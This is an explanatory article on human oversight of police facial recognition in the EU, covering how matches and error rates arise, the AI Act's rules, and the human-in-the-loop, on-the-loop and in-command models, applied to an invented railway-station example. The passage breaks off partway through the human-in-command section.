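# Human oversight of facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in the EU: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command

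## What is remote biometric identification, and how does a match arise?

Remote biometric identification (RBI) means finding out who someone is from their face, voice, gait or another bodily trait without their active involvement. Software compares a sample of the trait with a reference database and reports a match when it finds a stored sample that may come from the same person. Police facial recognition is the best-known form. Police may park a van with cameras in a shopping street to look for wanted people among passers-by, or compare a security camera still of a burglar with their photograph archive.

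Some matches are wrong and can lead the police to question or arrest the wrong person. Human oversight is one way the EU addresses that risk. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission named three models of it: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. How much people can do under any of these models depends on what the software shows them, and therefore on how a match arises.

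Police forces in the EU publish little about their deployments, but the police in Western Australia put their procedure and results online after a five-month trial of live facial recognition that ended on 31 October 2026.

### From the camera to the police officer

Suppose a woman walks past the police van in Perth. A camera on or near the vehicle records her and everyone around her. Software finds the part of each video frame that contains a face and converts her face into a template, a string of numbers that represents its features. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give eye distance and nose length as examples of what such software measures. Current systems typically use a neural network that learned its own features from a large set of photographs, so individual numbers in the template need not correspond to nameable features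 such as nose length.

The software next compares her template with that of every person on the watchlist, the set of people for whom a live system searches. According to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, a page that sets out the trial for the public, the list held people with outstanding warrants, suspects in serious offences, people under lawful restrictions, missing persons, and people who might harm themselves or others. Each comparison yields a similarity score, which rises as the two templates become more alike. Many systems treat the templates as two arrows, a and b, in a space of several hundred dimensions and take the cosine of the angle between them:

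s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Before the deployment, the police choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. If all the woman's scores fall below it, the operator's screen shows her face only in pixelated form and, according to the force, the system deletes her data immediately. If any score exceeds it, the system raises an alert, the term for a match in a live system.

The next step is match review, in which a person checks the match before anyone acts on it. Officers in Western Australia consider how alike the images look, the similarity score, and environmental and technical factors. If they find the alert credible, one of them may approach the woman and ask who she is. Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds to arrest anyone or use police powers. Col Blanch, the police commissioner, likened the procedure to what an officer does when a member of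 the public points out a suspect, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). The comparison fairly describes the officer's next step but not the scale of the system, which scanned more than a million faces in five months.

One organisation usually makes the software and another uses it, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, gives them different duties. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. The police in Perth have not named their supplier, but Biometric Update, a trade news site, noticed the logo of the Japanese company NEC in a police video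 and reported that the force's privacy assessment covered NEC's software. If NEC is the supplier, it would be the provider in the Act's terms and the police force would be the deployer. A force that built its own system and put it into service under its own name would be both.

### What a similarity score measures

A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two faces belong to one person. The software computes the score from two images alone. The chance that they show the same person also depends on something that neither image contains, namely how likely it was, before any comparison, that this passer-by would be this wanted person. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, joins the two:

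odds after the comparison = odds before the comparison × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often two images of the same person reach a given score than two images of different people do. In an invented case, a score has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If the wanted man could be anywhere in a city, and the odds that the image shows him were 1 to 100,000 before the comparison, they are 1 to 10 afterwards, a probability of about 9%. If detectives already knew that he was one of 21 people in a room, the same score would change the odds from 1 to 20 to 500 to 1, a probability of 99.8%.

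People easily mistake a similarity score for the probability that two images show the same person. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe a police search for a suspect's likely identity and give "score 8/10 that this is Person A" as an example. A score can be read that way only if someone has first checked, in the same kind of search, what share of pairs with that score showed the same person. The mistake also affects policing on the street. Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* summarised research on two British trials that used scores from zero to one. The higher the score, the more likely officers were to assume that the algorithm was right.

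Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which the system reports two different people as the same person, but increases missed matches, in which someone on the watchlist passes the camera and no alert follows. If ten people on the watchlist pass a camera among 100,000 others, a system with a threshold of 0.60 might raise alerts for nine of the ten and for 20 strangers. At 0.70, it might raise alerts for seven of the ten and for two strangers. No threshold eliminates both errors if the software scores some pairs of strangers as more alike than two poor photographs of the same person.

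The Western Australia Police Force calls its threshold conservative, meaning that it would rather miss people than stop the wrong ones. A force searching for a lost child might reasonably choose otherwise, since missing the child would be much worse than a few needless conversations. The choice belongs to the deployer as much as to the provider, and officers in the British trials could change the threshold themselves.

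The length of the watchlist matters too, because the system compares each face with everyone on the list. If one in ten million comparisons between strangers yields a false match, a list of 1,000 people produces roughly one false alert for every 10,000 passers-by, and a list of 10,000 produces roughly one for every 1,000. A force that doubles its list without changing the threshold can therefore expect about twice as many false alerts from the same crowd.

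### Two ways to state the error rate

By the end of its trial, the police force had scanned 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments at 43 locations. The system generated 292 alerts, and the police classed nine of them as incorrect. The force published an error rate of 0.00065%, which is nine divided by the number of faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 3.1%.

The interim results already showed the gap. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gave the police figures for the first three months, with a published error rate of 0.0009%. A British force reported even fewer errors. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) covered 38 deployments between October 2023 and February 2025, with watchlists that held 1,322 identities in all. The figures in the last column below come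 from dividing the published counts.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Incorrect alerts | Errors per face scanned | Errors per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, first three months (Qazinform) | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, whole trial (Western Australia Police Force) | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |
| Essex (Biometric Update) | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.00026% | 1.6% |

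For someone walking past the van, the relevant figure is the false alert rate per face scanned, which was about one in 153,000 in Western Australia. An officer looking at an alert needs the false alert rate per alert, which was about one in 32. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that police should publish both rates, along with the interventions that followed and any errors discovered later. This is sensible, because the rate per face divides the false alerts by a huge number of people the police were never looking for.

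The share of alerts that are false also depends on the crowd. False alerts increase with the number of strangers who pass, and correct alerts with the number of people on the list who pass, so false alerts make up a larger share when few people on the list are present. At the Perth Royal Show, police scanned 223,749 faces and got only 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 in the rest of the trial. If false alerts had occurred there at the trial's average rate per face, one or two of the 15 would have been false, or about a tenth. This projection shows why an officer at a fairground should not assume that only 3.1% of alerts will be false, as in the trial as a whole.

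These percentages are also rough, because they rest on nine events in Western Australia and one in Essex. An early tally of the Australian trial in Biometric Update had two incorrect alerts out of 33, or 6%. An average can also hide differences between demographic groups. The Eurasia Review piece points to ongoing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which performance varies with the algorithm, the test conditions and the demographic group. The Western Australian force cites laboratory tests that found minimal demographic variation, but adds that this result came from controlled environments.

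The totals also exclude missed matches, meaning people on the list who passed the cameras without an alert. The totals therefore cannot show whether the threshold was well chosen.

It is also unclear what the police count as an incorrect alert. According to Infobae, Blanch told reporters that nobody was arrested in the nine cases and that each led to a conversation and some questions. If so, either officers checking the screen caught none of the false matches, or the force does not count the ones they dismissed there. The first would reflect badly on match review, and the second would mean that the published figure understates the number of mistakes the software makes.

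Critics in Australia challenged the figure on other grounds. Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia argued that the true error rate will be known only after the 122 people arrested have been through the courts, and that it would be 50% if half of them escaped conviction. But a court may acquit someone the software identified correctly, because a person can be on the list without being guilty. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre made the stronger argument that every mistaken match involves a real person whom the police may stop or question because of an algorithm's error.

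### Searches of recorded images

A search of recorded images starts from a picture the police already have, often called the probe, such as a still from a shop's security camera or a frame from a witness's phone. The software makes a template from the probe and compares it with every record in a database, such as a force's archive of custody photographs. The search returns a candidate list, which ranks the possible matches by similarity score, rather than an alert.

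The difference matters to the person checking the results. A live system raises no alert for most people who pass. If an operator sets a search to return the ten most similar faces, it returns ten whether or not the culprit is in the database, and the top candidate may be there only because everyone else looks even less like the culprit. Some systems also apply a threshold, which shortens the list and may leave it empty, with the same trade-off between false and missed matches as before. The reviewer has to choose among faces that the software selected for their resemblance to the probe, and has no one present to ask for an identity card.

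The purpose often differs too. Live systems mostly help officers locate someone whose name they know, whereas a search of recorded images may be how detectives first get a name for an unknown person, according to the Eurasia Review article. It cites British government figures of more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, so they are a routine part of police work.

Police can also search recorded footage for someone they have already identified. In one example from the European Commission's draft, investigators of an armed robbery recognise a man on the security footage who appears in police records. They then search for his facial template in video from nearby transport hubs to find out where he was and when.

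### Which systems count as remote

The AI Act separates identification from verification. Biometric identification establishes who a person is by comparing their biometric data with the data of individuals in a database. Biometric verification is a one-to-one check that a person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Remote biometric identification (RBI) is identification without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance. The Act leaves verification out because it probably has only a minor impact on fundamental rights, while RBI may process the biometric data of many people who do nothing to take part, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 17* page.

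Whether identification counts as remote depends less on distance than on whether the person takes part. In the Commission's draft examples, a metro gate that opens for passengers who present their faces to a sensor is not remote. Cameras on the ceiling of the same station are remote if they are used to identify people for surveillance, even if a sign announces them, because being informed is not the same as taking part. A police officer's body camera that films a demonstration of hundreds of people is also remote. Comparing a suspect's custody photograph with a police database is not, since the Commission regards the suspect as actively involved.

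Some of the Commission's borderline examples are harder to reconcile. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph performs verification, but the Commission would class the gate as RBI if it also compared the face with a criminal database. Yet the draft treats a checkpoint around a public event as outside RBI even though its scanner compares each visitor with a watchlist of terrorism suspects, provided that notices warn people in advance and that they must stand in a marked zone and face the sensor. The traveller at the gate also knowingly faces a sensor. Perhaps the distinction is that the traveller takes part in the passport check and not in the database search, but the Commission does not say so explicitly. The classification matters in practice because a false match at the event checkpoint arises in the same way as one from a police van.

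The Act also distinguishes RBI systems by timing. A real-time system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay. Any other RBI system is post-remote and searches material that already existed, such as a stadium's recordings after a fight in the stands. The preamble provides that nobody should be able to escape the real-time rules by building in a minor delay, but it does not specify how many minutes make a delay significant. The distinction matters because the Act bans real-time RBI by police in publicly accessible places, with exceptions. The police van in Perth would be a real-time system, and a search of a photograph archive would be post-remote.

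### The legal force of the EU documents

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds providers and deployers directly. Its definitions and first set of bans already apply. Remote biometric identification systems that are not banned are high-risk under the Act, and the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026 after an amending law postponed the date.

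The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the source of the three oversight models, are advice from an expert group and bind nobody.

The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the Act. It published the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which supply the examples of metro gates and event checkpoints, on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) page on 19 May 2026. They were apparently still a draft in mid-November, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) described them as one. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. Even after adoption, they will not be law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the text is not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU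 can interpret the Act with authority.

The guidelines of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) chiefly interpret data protection law, which governs police use of facial images together with the AI Act. They do not bind the courts, but the board's members include the national authorities that enforce data protection law, so a police force that departs from the guidelines should expect to have to explain why.

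## What do human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command mean?

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command are three ways for people to keep control of an AI system. Roughly, a person can intervene in each decision, supervise the system as it runs, or decide whether to use it at all. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, included all three in its guidelines of April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page lists them as ways to achieve oversight, which is part of the first of seven requirements for AI systems.

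The group wrote its definitions for every kind of AI, so they do not mention faces or watchlists. They are also short, and their meaning depends heavily on individual words.

### The three definitions

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. A person must be able to intervene in every cycle, not just a sample or the doubtful cases, whether or not they ever do. The group did not explain what a decision cycle is, which makes a large difference for facial recognition. In the Perth trial, the software made a decision on each of about 1.38 million faces, and officers reviewed the 292 alerts that resulted. Officers could therefore intervene in every cycle if a cycle is an alert, but in only about one in 4,700 if a cycle is a face.

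The definition ends with a remark that intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". It would have been neither for the larger count in Perth. No team of officers could have compared more than a million faces with a watchlist, and even if one could, it would have had to look closely at a huge number of people who were of no interest to the police and whose faces the system otherwise pixelates.

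Human-on-the-loop (HOTL) means that humans can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. The definition joins two tasks that usually fall to different people at different times. An engineer might choose the photographs for training the software, and an operator might watch the screen two years later. Under a literal reading, only the engineer can intervene. The group did not specify what the operator may do on noticing a problem. It presumably did not mean that the operator should only watch, but a police force that wanted to do the minimum could read the definition that way.

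Human-in-command (HIC) is the capability to oversee the overall activity of the system, including its wider economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and the ability to decide when and how to use the system in any particular situation. The group gave three examples of what this can include:

- deciding not to use the system in a particular situation
- setting how much discretion people have while they use it
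- making sure that someone can override a decision made by the system.

The last example is odd here, because most people would expect someone in or on the loop to override single decisions. A police commissioner who decides not to send the van to a demonstration is in command in the plain sense of the word, but an officer who dismisses an alert is not. The wording suggests that the person in command guarantees that officers can dismiss alerts, and need not dismiss any personally.

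Two more rules follow the definitions. Public enforcers, such as authorities that supervise legal compliance, must be able to exercise oversight within their mandate. Other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive testing and the stricter governance it needs.

This last rule treats human oversight and testing as partial substitutes. That makes sense for a police force that wants to stop reviewing matches, because it would need much better evidence about false matches before the risk was acceptable. Applying the rule in reverse is more dangerous, because an organisation may test its software less on the grounds that a person checks the results. That would be reasonable only if the person reliably caught the errors that testing would have found, and finding out whether they do requires a different kind of testing.

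### Where the terms come from

People used "in the loop" and "on the loop" about weapons long before the expert group used them about AI in general. Baum and Laux (2026) note in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the terms have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, where the distinction bears directly on whether the use of force is lawful. In a well-known version of the distinction, from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop can do so by itself, under the supervision of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop acts without any human input.

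The expert group loosened both terms when it adopted them in 2019. A weapon with a human in the loop waits for the person, whereas an AI system under the guidelines only has to let the person intervene. A human on the loop can stop a weapon in action, whereas the guidelines provide for intervention during the design cycle and monitoring once the system is operating. The group may have had good reasons, since a system that recommends films has no moment comparable to firing a missile. But facial recognition does have such a moment, when officers decide whether to stop someone, and there the older weapons definitions are more informative.

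Human-in-command has a different origin. In a 2017 opinion on AI, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society organisations, called for a "human-in-command" approach in which machines remain machines and people keep control over them at all times. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion as the committee's rapporteur, later joined the expert group, whose member list gives the committee as one of her affiliations. She is the likeliest link between the two texts. The committee stated a principle for society as a whole, which the expert group turned into something an organisation can do with a particular system.

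### From the 2018 draft to the final text

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work, describes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) how the Commission set it up in June 2018 as an independent body and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The 52 members came from companies such as Google, Airbus and Bosch, from universities, and from consumer, labour and digital rights organisations, but none was listed as affiliated with a police force.

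The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published for consultation on 18 December 2018, does not mention the three models. The draft listed ten requirements in alphabetical order, including "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)". Under that heading, the group recommended more or earlier human intervention where a system has a greater impact on society. It also wanted people who use AI at work to be free to depart from the system's recommendations.

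The draft received more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group also met representatives of the member states before it delivered the revised text in March. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, found that the revision kept many core elements in a more streamlined framework. That is a fair description of the whole text, but the revision also changed the content on oversight.

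The difference is clearest in the rule about testing. The draft required more testing and governance for more autonomous systems, whereas the final text requires more when a person can exercise less oversight. The two rules give nearly the same result for a driverless car, but different results for a search of recorded images. The search software has little autonomy, since it only returns a ranked list of faces, so the draft would have required relatively little testing and governance. But a detective who cannot tell the culprit from a lookalike has little real oversight of that list, so the final text would require more, provided that "can exercise" refers to what the detective is actually able to judge.

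The draft also listed questions for organisations to ask themselves, including whether a self-learning system has a "stop button". Another passage, on what to do when a system fails, mentioned systems that ask a human operator before they continue. Such systems are closer to the weapons debate's idea of a human in the loop than the definition the group later adopted.

In the draft, the group said the final version would have tailored lists of questions for four uses of AI, including profiling and law enforcement. The final guidelines contain only a general list, so a police force that wants to apply the three models has to work out the details itself.

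### What the group wrote about identifying people

The guidelines also discuss identifying and tracking individuals with AI, and give face recognition as an example of a technology that can identify people involuntarily and on a large scale. The group accepted that identification is sometimes desirable, for instance to detect fraud, money laundering or the financing of terrorism. But it warned that automatic identification raises strong legal and ethical concerns, partly because it may affect people psychologically and socially in unexpected ways. It called for a clear definition of whether, when and how anyone may use AI to identify people automatically, and for a distinction between identifying and tracking a person, and between targeted and mass surveillance.

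Existing law must clearly warrant the use of such technology. If consent is the legal basis, organisations must develop practical ways for people to give meaningful, verified consent.

The draft was stricter on this last point. Under the heading "Identification without Consent", the High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed to assume by default that people had not consented to identification where neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly warranted it. The members noted in the draft that they had not agreed on how far the areas in that chapter raised concerns. The final wording suits policing better in one respect, because the police rarely rely on consent when they look for a suspect. But it drops the default that favoured passers-by and leaves the matter to what the law permits.

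Neither version connects this passage to the oversight models, which makes sense if the concern is being identified at all. An officer who carefully checks every alert may avoid stopping the wrong person in the street, but by then the system has already compared that person's face with the watchlist.

### How EU bodies restated the models in 2020

After the guidelines appeared, organisations tried out the list of questions until December 2019, and the group published a revised version in July 2020. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) is a self-assessment, meant to help organisations find the risks that their systems might create and the measures that would reduce them. On oversight, it repeats the definitions of the three models and asks which of them apply to the system, with the instruction to choose as many as appropriate. It then turns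 to practical matters:

- whether the people concerned have had specific training in oversight
- whether the organisation can detect and respond to harmful effects
- whether a stop button or a procedure can safely abort an operation
- whether the organisation has taken extra measures for a system that learns by itself or acts autonomously.

ALTAI lets an organisation tick several boxes, which clarifies a point the guidelines left open, that a police force can combine the models. For example, a commissioner can be in command of a deployment in which an operator monitors the system and officers check each alert. The training question is also useful, because none of the three definitions mentions competence. But ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment, and an organisation can tick "human-in-the-loop" without showing that the human ever changes a result.

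The European Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that, according to feedback on the guidelines, existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Its proposals for legislation describe four forms that oversight could take, without using the loop terms. A person may have to review and validate an output before it takes effect, as with the refusal of social security benefits. The output may take effect at once, with human review available afterwards, as with the refusal of a credit card. Someone may monitor the system in operation and be able to intervene in real time or switch it off, as with a stop button in a driverless car. Or people may restrict the system at the design stage, for example so that the car stops driving when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

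These are clearer than the 2019 definitions because each specifies when the person acts and what happens to the output in the meantime. Nothing in the list corresponds to human-in-command. The Commission addressed whether to use a technology at all in a separate passage on RBI, where it promised a European debate on the circumstances, if any, that might justify using RBI.

Official sources still use the older labels, but their meaning has drifted somewhat. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal, describes human-in-the-loop as the AI making a suggestion and a person validating or correcting it before the action goes ahead. This is closer to the first form in the White Paper, or to a weapon that waits for a command, than to the expert group's definition. One official may therefore use "human in the loop" to mean that a person can object, while another uses it to mean that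 nothing happens until a person agrees.

### A gate or a switch

Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute propose replacing the spatial metaphor of being "in" or "on" the loop with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing.

In their terms, a person is in the loop of a decision process, and works as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, change or override the output, or intervene in the process itself. For example, a mandatory signature is a gate even if the official signs routinely, while a chance to object within ten minutes is a switch because the decision takes effect if nobody objects in that time.

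To show that earlier schemes missed this, Baum and Laux use a well-known scale of automation that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The move from level 5 to level 6 is one of several steps on the scale, but it means that when the human is busy, asleep or out of the room, the computer goes ahead instead of doing nothing.

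When a police shift is understaffed, the type of oversight would determine which kind of error follows. If officers must approve each alert before anyone acts on it (human-in-the-loop), unreviewed alerts lead to no action, and a wanted man may walk away. If the system's alerts are acted on unless an officer intervenes (human-on-the-loop), the same alerts could send a patrol after the wrong person. The distinction offers less protection when a reviewer is present but inattentive, because approving every alert lets through the same errors as never objecting to one.

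The right term also depends on which process it describes. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver intervenes, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to react. The driver must approve each lane change and can override the route, but can at most adjust the emergency braking settings in advance. Similarly, facial recognition software can report a match without a person, but under rules like those in Perth, a person is necessary for the police to stop someone because of it. A statement that "the system has a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the loop ends with the match or with the stop.

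Switches differ in when they work. A person who watches operations live and can step in at once is a synchronous switch. A person who reads the logs every week is an asynchronous switch, because the logged decisions have already taken effect and the review can improve only later ones. A person who sets limits before the system runs, and revises them with experience, is an anticipatory switch. Baum and Laux also count a delayed review as synchronous if the reviewer can still stop each decision, as when an office collects a week's decisions and releases them only after review.

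The paper is a conceptual proposal and reports no experiment. It deliberately omits a broad survey of how others use the terms, and it does not claim to interpret the wording of the AI Act. Its definitions should therefore be judged by whether they help to sort real cases, and the guidelines are a good place to try them.

### Testing the guidelines

In an imaginary system, an operator sees each alert for ten seconds. Unless the operator objects, the system then sends the alert to officers on the street with an instruction to stop the person. This meets the guidelines' definition of human-in-the-loop because the operator can intervene in every decision cycle. Baum and Laux would class the operator as a switch, and therefore as on the loop. Their classification is more useful because most people who hear that an officer "checks" each match would expect officers not to act on a match that nobody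 has checked.

The expert group counted intervention during the design cycle as human-on-the-loop, and the White Paper also treats design constraints as a form of oversight. Baum and Laux focus on the time when a system is running. They accept rules made in advance as a kind of oversight only if the rules target a live decision process and fit the particular place where the organisation uses the system. People must also be able to inspect the results and revise the rules during the life of the system, because a choice that nobody can revisit is design rather than oversight.

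By this standard, setting the similarity threshold counts as human-on-the-loop oversight if the police do it for each deployment and adjust the threshold after looking at the false alerts. The provider's choice of training photographs mostly does not count, unless the provider keeps monitoring the system and retrains it. That seems right, because if designing a machine counted as oversight, every machine would have a human on the loop.

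The White Paper's forms can go through the same test.

| Form of oversight in the White Paper | Nearest model in the guidelines | Role under the test of Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|
| Person validates output before it takes effect | Human-in-the-loop | Gate |
| Output takes effect at once, with human review afterwards | None exactly | Asynchronous switch if the review changes later decisions |
| Person monitors live and can intervene or deactivate | Human-on-the-loop, or human-in-the-loop if they can intervene in every decision | Synchronous switch |
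| People restrict the system at the design stage | Human-on-the-loop | Anticipatory switch if they can revise the limits, otherwise design |

The second row shows a weakness in the newer scheme. When a bank's software refuses a credit card and an employee reverses the refusal a week later, the employee corrects one person's case and may leave the software as it was. Baum and Laux describe asynchronous review as something that shapes future behaviour, so redress for an individual, which is what the customer wants, has no obvious place in it. Redress also differs between banking and policing, because a bank can still issue the card, whereas the police can apologise for a mistaken stop but cannot undo it.

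Human-in-command has no row because it concerns whether the system runs in a given situation, under what conditions, and with what effects on society, while the other two models concern how a system reaches its outputs. Baum and Laux have no separate category for it, but their test can be applied one level up. If the van may not leave the station without the commissioner's authorisation, the commissioner is a gate for the deployment. If the commissioner can only call it back, the commissioner is a switch. Neither role involves looking at faces, so a force could have excellent reviewers but nobody who asks whether it should be scanning the crowd, or a very cautious commissioner but careless reviewers.

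### Holding a position and exercising oversight

All the definitions so far describe a position, which a person can hold without doing much. Baum and Laux therefore define a human overseer separately, as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor operations and intervene where necessary, and is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. They concede that "substantially" is hard to measure without agreement on what is safe enough.

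From this they conclude, contrary to the guidelines, that oversight always belongs to someone on the loop. They argue that a person whose approval the process requires is part of that process and lacks the distance to supervise it. One person may fill both roles, but the roles may then conflict. They suggest that an organisation either add a second layer, in which someone independent reviews patterns across many decisions, or design the system to reveal disagreements between the reviewer and an independent benchmark.

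The warning about distance is sound, but the strict conclusion is less convincing for match review. An officer who compares two photographs and rejects the match stops it from going forward, and also meets their definition of an overseer by monitoring the system and intervening to reduce a risk it created. Saying that the officer does this "as" a person on the loop preserves the theory but doesn't change the officer's work. The second layer is the more useful idea, because an officer who sees one alert at a time cannot notice when false alerts fall mostly on one group of people.

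Baum and Laux also distinguish reviewers by where their judgment comes from. In complementary intelligence, the person could in principle reach the same judgment by independent means, like a judge who weighs a risk score alongside the rest of the case. In hybrid intelligence, the judgment depends on the system's own representations. Their example is a hospital clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that they now perceive danger in its terms, even when they overrule it. An officer who compares two faces unaided seems closer to the judge. An officer who has learned over months that a score of 0.7 "usually means it's him" has become more like the clinician, and is therefore a weaker check on the software.

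Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, but it does not require any of the three models by name. A police force therefore cannot comply just by declaring that it keeps a human in the loop. For RBI, the article in effect requires a human in the loop, because a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for police, migration, border or asylum work. For high-risk systems in general, Baum and Laux suggest that a well-run off switch under Article 14 may protect people better than an official who approves everything.

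The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines "meaningful" and "effective" oversight of automated decisions in a paper that suggests what "effectively" might require (EDPS, 2025). Oversight is meaningful if people are actively involved in a way that improves the system's decisions and is more than a formality. It is effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Both depend on results, so a force cannot establish either just by showing that it has assigned reviewers. It would need to know how many false matches and how many correct ones its reviewers reject, and the figures from Perth include neither number.

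## How would each oversight model run the same facial recognition system?

In this invented example, the police run live facial recognition in the entrance hall of a railway station. Each day, the cameras scan 40,000 faces and the software compares them with a watchlist. It correctly flags 5 people who are on the list and raises a false alert for 1 face in 10,000, or 4 faces, which makes about 9 alerts a day.

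This false alert rate is higher than recent police results in Britain. The London Metropolitan Police's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), records a total of about four million faces, 2,400 alerts and 13 false alerts from January to 7 September, or roughly one false alert per 300,000 faces. At Oxford Circus on 12 February, the force scanned an estimated 41,000 faces and got 9 alerts, as in the invented station. It recorded none of them as false, but six led to no action. The invented rate might come from a lower threshold or poorer cameras, and it makes errors frequent enough to follow through a single day.

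### Human-in-the-loop: nothing happens until someone confirms

At 8:15, the software flags Anna, a commuter who resembles a wanted woman. An operator sees her picture next to the watchlist photo, along with the similarity score and the reason the police want the other woman. If the operator rejects the match, Anna catches her train and never hears about it. If the operator confirms it, an officer in the hall looks at her, walks over and asks who she is. If the operator is busy, the alert lapses, which benefits Anna but would also benefit a wanted man who walked past at the same moment.

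The operator has little time, because Anna covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds at a normal walking pace and may be on a platform by then. The pictures may also be poor, and the operator cannot ask her anything. The officer in the hall has better information, being able to see her height, her age and how she moves, and to check her name.

British Transport Police, the force for Britain's railways, used this model when it began a trial at London stations in February 2026. Under its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), an operator assesses each alert and an engagement officer, who may approach the person, makes the final decision. Both must consider whether the person's appearance, the system or the surroundings affected the result. As in Perth, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention.

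A false match that passes both checks can still lead to more than a short conversation. If the person refuses to cooperate, an officer who genuinely believes they must act at once may use police powers before completing the identity checks. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that a man named Thompson says he was detained for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. For Anna, a half-hour detention would mean missing her train and giving an awkward explanation at work, and colleagues might see her with the police.

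### Human-on-the-loop: action follows unless someone cancels it

Now suppose the same alert goes straight to a patrol with an instruction to stop Anna. A supervisor sees the alert at the same time and has 20 seconds to cancel the stop. The supervisor has the same pictures and score as the operator did, but the patrol sets off if the supervisor is too busy to respond.

The patrol may still notice that Anna is not the wanted woman. If the officers judge the match themselves before they approach her, a person is in the loop for the stop, although nobody is in the loop for sending the patrol. How much this protects her depends on their orders. Officers told to stop someone may think their job is simply to do so, whereas officers told of a possible match know that they have to judge it.

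A ticket gate that locks automatically stops a passenger before anyone checks the match. Anna's ticket fails, people queue behind her, and she may not know why. If the supervisor cancels the alert after 15 seconds, the gate opens, but she has already been held up in front of other passengers. Under human-in-the-loop, a rejected match does not affect her. The argument for automatic locking is that it also stops the five people who really are on the list from boarding a train while an operator is still deciding.

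The software will probably give Anna a similar score the next day, because neither her face nor the watchlist photograph has changed. The four false alerts a day may therefore fall repeatedly on the same few commuters. A supervisor who can only cancel individual alerts would have to cancel Anna's every morning. One who can also tell the system to ignore this pair of faces would prevent the repeat alerts, but the system would then have to store a record of Anna, even if it normally deletes the faces of people who are not on the list.

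### Human-in-command: someone decides whether Anna passes a camera at all

In the third version, a police superintendent decides where the cameras go, what hours they run, who is on the watchlist and what threshold applies. The superintendent never looks at Anna's picture. They make these decisions days before she arrives, based on crime reports, the results of earlier deployments and the number of officers available.

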